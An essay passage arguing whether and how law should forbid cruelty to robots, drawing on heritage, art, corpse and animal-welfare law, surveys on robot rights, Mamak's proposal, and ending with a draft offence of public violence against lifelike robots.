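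Even when the robot belongs to someone else, property law is mainly about damage. If a man kicks his neighbour's robot dog and it yelps but is undamaged, he has probably committed no crime of damage, and she could recover very little by suing him. Flattery adds that a property law exists to spare owners a loss, whereas the law his argument supports would protect people whom the man might go on to mistreat. Such a law would have to bind owners too, as some laws already do by stopping them from destroying things that feel nothing.

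### Things that owners may not destroy

In England, the Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990 protects buildings officially listed for their special architectural or historic interest. The owner of a listed building needs permission to demolish it or alter its character, and demolishing it without permission can lead to two years in prison. The Act separately punishes anyone who deliberately damages a listed building that they would otherwise be entitled to damage, which in practice usually means the owner.

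These rules protect the public, including people not yet born, from losing something irreplaceable. The same reason might justify protecting the first robot dog ever made, but not one that a shop can replace.

American law gives a similar power to artists. Under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, a painter or sculptor can prevent the destruction of a work "of recognized stature" even after selling it. In 2013 a developer whitewashed the graffiti at 5Pointz, a group of warehouses he owned in Queens, New York, where he had let artists paint for years. A judge ordered him to pay 21 of the artists $6.75 million for 45 works, and an appeal court upheld the award in 2020.

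The artist can waive this right in writing, and for works made since the Act took effect, the right ends when the artist dies. The Act protects the artist's interest in the work. If it protected paintings for their own sake, neither rule would make sense, since a painting is no less worth keeping after the painter dies. A robot dog's designer might have a similar interest in the prototype, but hardly in each of the thousands of copies the company sells.

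A corpse is a closer comparison. It feels nothing but looks like something that could, and the law protects it in private as well as in public. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state laws, makes it a crime to treat a corpse in a way that one knows would "outrage ordinary family sensibilities". Ohio's statute has similar wording and adds a more serious offence of outraging the sensibilities of the community.

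Laws against mistreating corpses most obviously protect relatives, but they also cover corpses with no living relatives. The dead person may have a stake too. Feinberg thought that some interests, such as the interest in one's good name, outlast death, and most people care while alive about what will happen to their bodies. These laws show that a legislature can forbid private mistreatment of something that feels nothing, but they don't provide a reason to do so for robots, because a robot dog was never a person and no one expects to become one.

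### Laws against cruelty to animals

Flattery notes that laws protecting animals usually rest on the view that animals are sentient. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, makes this explicit. It covers vertebrates, and ministers may extend it to other animals only if scientific evidence satisfies them that those animals can feel pain or suffer. The Act's best-known offence is causing unnecessary suffering. Parliament couldn't protect robot dogs just by extending the Act to them, because nobody can commit that offence against something that cannot suffer.

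Flattery replies that a community of strict Kantians could have passed laws against cruelty to animals without believing that animals matter for their own sake. France's Grammont law of 1850 would have suited such a community fairly well. It punished people who mistreated domestic animals, but only if they did it in public, so a carter could be fined for beating his horse in the street but not in his stable. A decree in 1959 removed the requirement that the mistreatment be public.

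The Grammont law is a useful precedent for Darling because it at first punished only public cruelty to animals, a limit that matters to passers-by but not to the horse. It also gives reason to doubt that such a law would stay narrow, since it was later extended to private cruelty. That extension was a clear improvement because a horse mistreated in private could still suffer.

### What people want

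Darling's argument from public demand would not require a victim. She suggests that law should reflect what people in a society want. If many people feel strongly that nobody should abuse robots, a legislature has some reason to forbid it, even if the feeling has no further justification. If the legislature ignores such feelings, people may lose respect for a law that permits what disgusts them, or take matters into their own hands.

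Surveys can measure how many people want this. Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 American online workers to rate statements about eleven rights. The participants then read short cards about legal personhood, some of which gave examples such as companies and a river in New Zealand, and answered again. The averages below are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Right | Before the cards | After the cards |
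|---|---|---|
| Against cruel treatment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Free speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Making contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

People only slightly favoured protecting robots from cruelty. The first score for this protection was about a sixth of the way from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree". The statements did not specify whether the robots could feel, so some supporters may have been thinking of robots that suffer.

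People were less favourable to a statement that gave robots a "right" against cruel treatment than to one that left that word out. Lima and colleagues infer that people think cruelty to robots unacceptable but don't see a right as a reasonable way to prevent it, which suggests that Darling was wise to change her title. For the right to life, however, the least popular wording was that no one should be able to turn off or kill robots. People may accept a rule against cruelty but still want to be able to turn robots off.

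In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) gave 200 Americans a list of twenty rights and looked for rights that the same people tended to favour or oppose together. Voting, which Lima and colleagues didn't ask about, was in one group with holding office, owning property, fair wages and making contracts. Freedom from abuse was in another, with software updates, maintenance and access to energy. On a seven-point scale, support averaged 3.43 for the first group and 5.11 for the second.

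People's answers don't divide neatly into liberties and protections, as The Daily Beast divided rights, because a right not to be permanently terminated, which is plainly a protection, was grouped with voting. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that people may have understood abusing a robot as damaging somebody's property. If so, people were asking for a law that already exists. The average of 5.11 is for the whole group of rights, so we can't tell from it how popular freedom from abuse was by itself.

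More recent answers come from a study in which Yang and colleagues showed people clips of robot abuse. One group consisted of 68 people who had seen the two-footed or the humanoid robot and who gave relatively high weight to loyalty, authority and purity in their moral judgments. About 40% of them supported some kind of legal protection and 60% opposed it. More progressive viewers of the same clips tended to make protection depend on future developments, such as robots becoming sentient. People who had watched the spider-like robot lose its legs mostly saw no need for a new law, and one of them wrote that property law already protects robots.

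That is a lot of opposition from people who had just watched a robot being kicked, when their sympathy should have been strongest. But the question was badly designed. In the questionnaire published with their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues asked all at once whether society should have rules about how people treat robots, whether robots should have legal protection, and which rights would be important. Someone who wanted a rule against public cruelty but no rights for robots could reasonably have answered yes or no.

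So public support for protecting robots is mild and divided, and it depends on the robot and how researchers ask. Darling's argument requires stronger public feeling than this.

### Whether popularity would be enough

Suppose that feelings did grow stronger, and nine people in ten wanted to ban cruelty to robots. If that many people wanted a robot museum, that would be a good reason to build one. A criminal ban is different because it takes a freedom away from the tenth person. Majorities dislike many harmless things, and freedom is worth little if it covers only what most people approve of.

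In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), Hart held that nobody who values liberty could accept a right to be spared the distress of merely knowing that other people do things one considers wrong. On his view, being upset by the thought of a man kicking a robot dog in his garage gives nobody a claim to have him stopped.

The danger that a mob will attack a man who mistreats artefacts is a practical reason to act, but it is not enough to justify a ban. If it were, the groups most willing to use violence would get the most laws. The police should protect the man, whatever they think of his hobby.

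Darling could answer that public feeling seems to be enough reason to protect historic buildings. Nobody is injured when an owner knocks down a beautiful old house, and legislatures protect it because people care about it. But those people can never see the house again, whereas nobody else loses anything when a man kicks his own robot dog in private. Other people have a better complaint when he does it in front of them.

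### A ban on violence in public

The legal scholar Kamil Mamak would ban violence against robots in public but not in private. He compares such violence to public drinking and public nudity. Neither is bad in itself, but the law can spare other people from seeing it. His ban would protect the people who would otherwise witness the violence, and it would not require anyone to decide whether robots have moral status.

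Mamak would protect robots that look like people or animals, however simple they are inside. A highly intelligent robot shaped like a loaf of bread would have no protection. A police officer can see whether a robot is lifelike but may not know whether it has a social role. Only intentional violence would be punished, and artistic performances would be exempt. Mamak has Polish law in mind, under which public indecency is a petty offence, and he would punish violence against robots with a fine or a reprimand that left no criminal record.

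This is a better basis for a law than carry-over, because researchers have repeatedly found that people are upset when they watch someone hurt a robot. Mamak expects the discomfort to persist even if someone explains to the onlookers that they are mistaken and that robots feel nothing, as it did for the participants in Yang's experiment who felt bad for a robot they knew had no feelings.

Mamak's comparison with other petty offences is less convincing. Towns that ban drinking in the street are usually worried about fights, noise and broken glass as well as the sight of people drinking. He admits that people may also dislike public spitting and screaming, although few places ban them. Part of his answer is that violence against robots is a new problem and society is still deciding how to handle it. But novelty is also a reason to wait, because a legislature can't yet know whether people who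 see robots every day will come to find a kick no more upsetting than a slammed car door, or find it worse.

A ban based on what onlookers feel would also run into trouble in the United States. Texas once made it a crime to physically mistreat a flag in a way that the offender knew would seriously offend people likely to see it or find out about it. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that Texas could not punish a protester who had burned a flag, because the government may not suppress an idea just because people find it offensive. Most people who kick robots aren't expressing an idea, but some are. Sparrow mentions that Stampy, the robot dog that a woman kicked in Brisbane, is a model that the Russian military reportedly uses too. Someone could kick a robot of that model to protest against the war in Ukraine, and onlookers might be offended for that reason.

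Mamak also recognises that his ban could lead people to believe that robots matter for their own sake, since people sometimes learn from laws what to care about. He presents this as a side effect that some would welcome and others would count against the proposal. Bryson would presumably count it against. A legislature could make this effect less likely by putting the offence in its public order laws, next to indecency, rather than in its animal welfare laws.

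### Drinking and stressful jobs

A ban based on carry-over need not lead to bans on a third drink or stressful jobs, and there is a better reason for this than the one Flattery gives. Legislatures already accept the reasoning about alcohol and stress but rarely respond with a complete ban. They forbid drunk driving and the sale of alcohol to children, and they license bars. Police forces can limit overtime and offer counselling.

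In each case, the rule applies where the danger is greatest and leaves people alone elsewhere. The same approach to robots would begin with children, or with people whose job involved making robots cry out all day, if such a job existed, rather than with someone in a garage. It would also need evidence of the danger. Governments have plenty of that evidence for drunk driving, but they lack it for the mistreatment of robots.

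Flattery rightly points out that the worry about banning too much applies to any law that rests on indirect harm, including a law that protected animals only for people's sake. But nobody has to defend animal cruelty laws this way. Even if beating dogs had no effect on how anyone treats people, the dogs' pain would be a sufficient reason to forbid it.

### What the law says about AI

American legislators have been more concerned with denying rights to AI than with protecting robots. In 2022 Idaho passed a law that bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 that also covers land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law and bar them from owning property, running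 companies or marrying.

None of this would prevent a legislature from banning cruelty to robots. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals in the same laws, but both states still punish people who torture a dog. A ban imposes a duty on people and doesn't have to make the thing it protects a person. Even the Ohio bill would rule out only a ban that relied on robots' feelings, because something nonsentient can still be protected, as corpses already are in Ohio.

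No legislature appears to have made it an offence to mistreat one's own robot. Damage to other people's robots falls under ordinary property law.

In August 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let two of its Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, end a conversation in its consumer chat service when a user persists with harmful or abusive requests. The models are meant to do this only as a last resort, after attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, and not when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. The user can start a new conversation straight away.

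Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, now or in the future, and presented the measure as an easy precaution in case it does. This is the argument from the possibility of sentience, which gives no reason to protect a robot dog that certainly feels nothing. The method would suit either argument, though. It resembles Bryson's robot that avoids people who treat it roughly, and it restrains users without making them criminals.

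### A draft rule

A legislature that accepted Mamak's reasoning might pass something like this:

The law would make it an offence to use violence on a lifelike robot in a public place, in order to make it appear to suffer, when someone who has not chosen to watch can see or hear it. A lifelike robot would mean a machine that looks like a person or an animal and reacts to rough treatment as if in pain. The offence would apply whoever owns the robot and even if the owner agrees. It would not cover testing, repairing, moving or disposing of a robot, nor self-defence, artistic performance or protest. Only someone who saw or heard the violence could make a complaint, and the penalty would be a small fine without a criminal record.

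The rule can't just refer to "robots", because the definition in an international technical standard that Flattery quotes seems to include washing machines. Mamak's test of appearance excludes those, but it would include a motorised shop-window dummy that does nothing when someone hits it. The draft therefore also requires the artefact to react to mistreatment. A company that didn't want its robot dog covered by the law could leave out the yelp and the limp, a choice Flattery would support.

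Mistreatment means violence, whether or not the robot breaks, so insults and neglect don't count. The prosecution would have to prove that the accused wanted the robot to appear to suffer, which would often be difficult. Laughter and taunts, like those in Yang's clips, would be evidence, as would waiting for the robot to get up before kicking it again. Someone who lashed out in a temper would usually escape punishment. That seems right, because he wouldn't be punished for lashing out at an ordinary object he owned.

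Most of the exceptions follow from this requirement. An engineer who shoves a robot to test its balance knows that it will stagger, but he doesn't shove it for that reason. The same is true of someone who pushes a delivery robot off a ramp to let a wheelchair past. The exceptions are still worth listing, so that someone who kicks a police robot at a demonstration doesn't have to explain her motives in court. Some sadists would escape conviction by pretending to protest, but when the penalty is only a small fine, that is better than convicting protesters.

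The law would have to specify who may complain. Charities and inspectors act for animals, and the Privy Council wanted someone to represent the Hindu idol. A representative for the robot dog would have no interests to protect, since nothing is good or bad for the dog. The manufacturer would be a worse choice, because it could use complaints to protect its brand. If the law is meant to spare onlookers, they should decide whether to complain.

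The penalty has to be small for the same reason. An English court can imprison someone for up to five years for cruelty to an animal. Briefly upsetting a passer-by is much less serious, and the fine for it should be lower than the fine for breaking a neighbour's robot.

### The rule and the four cases

A man who kicks his neighbour's robot dog in the street to hear it yelp would commit the new offence if a passer-by also heard the yelp. If he broke the dog, he would also be guilty of the existing offence of criminal damage. The draft therefore criminalises something new only when the dog is undamaged or the neighbour has given him permission.

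The draft law would cover a man who kicks his own robot dog in front of children at a playground, but not one who does so in his living room, although children probably learn more at home. A legislature could add the words "or in front of a child", but that would make a parent's bad example a crime, and the law generally leaves parents free to swear, smoke and lose their tempers in front of their children. Because there is so little evidence about whether mistreating robots carries over to the treatment of living things, teachers and grandparents are better placed than the police to deal with this behaviour at home.

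The draft law would let a man smash his toaster with a hammer anywhere, as long as he cleared up afterwards. If a company sold a toaster with a face that screamed when hit, the law would probably cover it, and people in the street would probably be glad.

A man who kicks his robot dog alone in his garage commits no offence under a law that requires the act to take place "in a public place" and before a witness. To cover him, a legislature would have to remove both requirements, as France in effect did for animals in 1959. France had a reason to do so, because animals can also feel mistreatment in private, but that reason does not apply to a robot that cannot feel.
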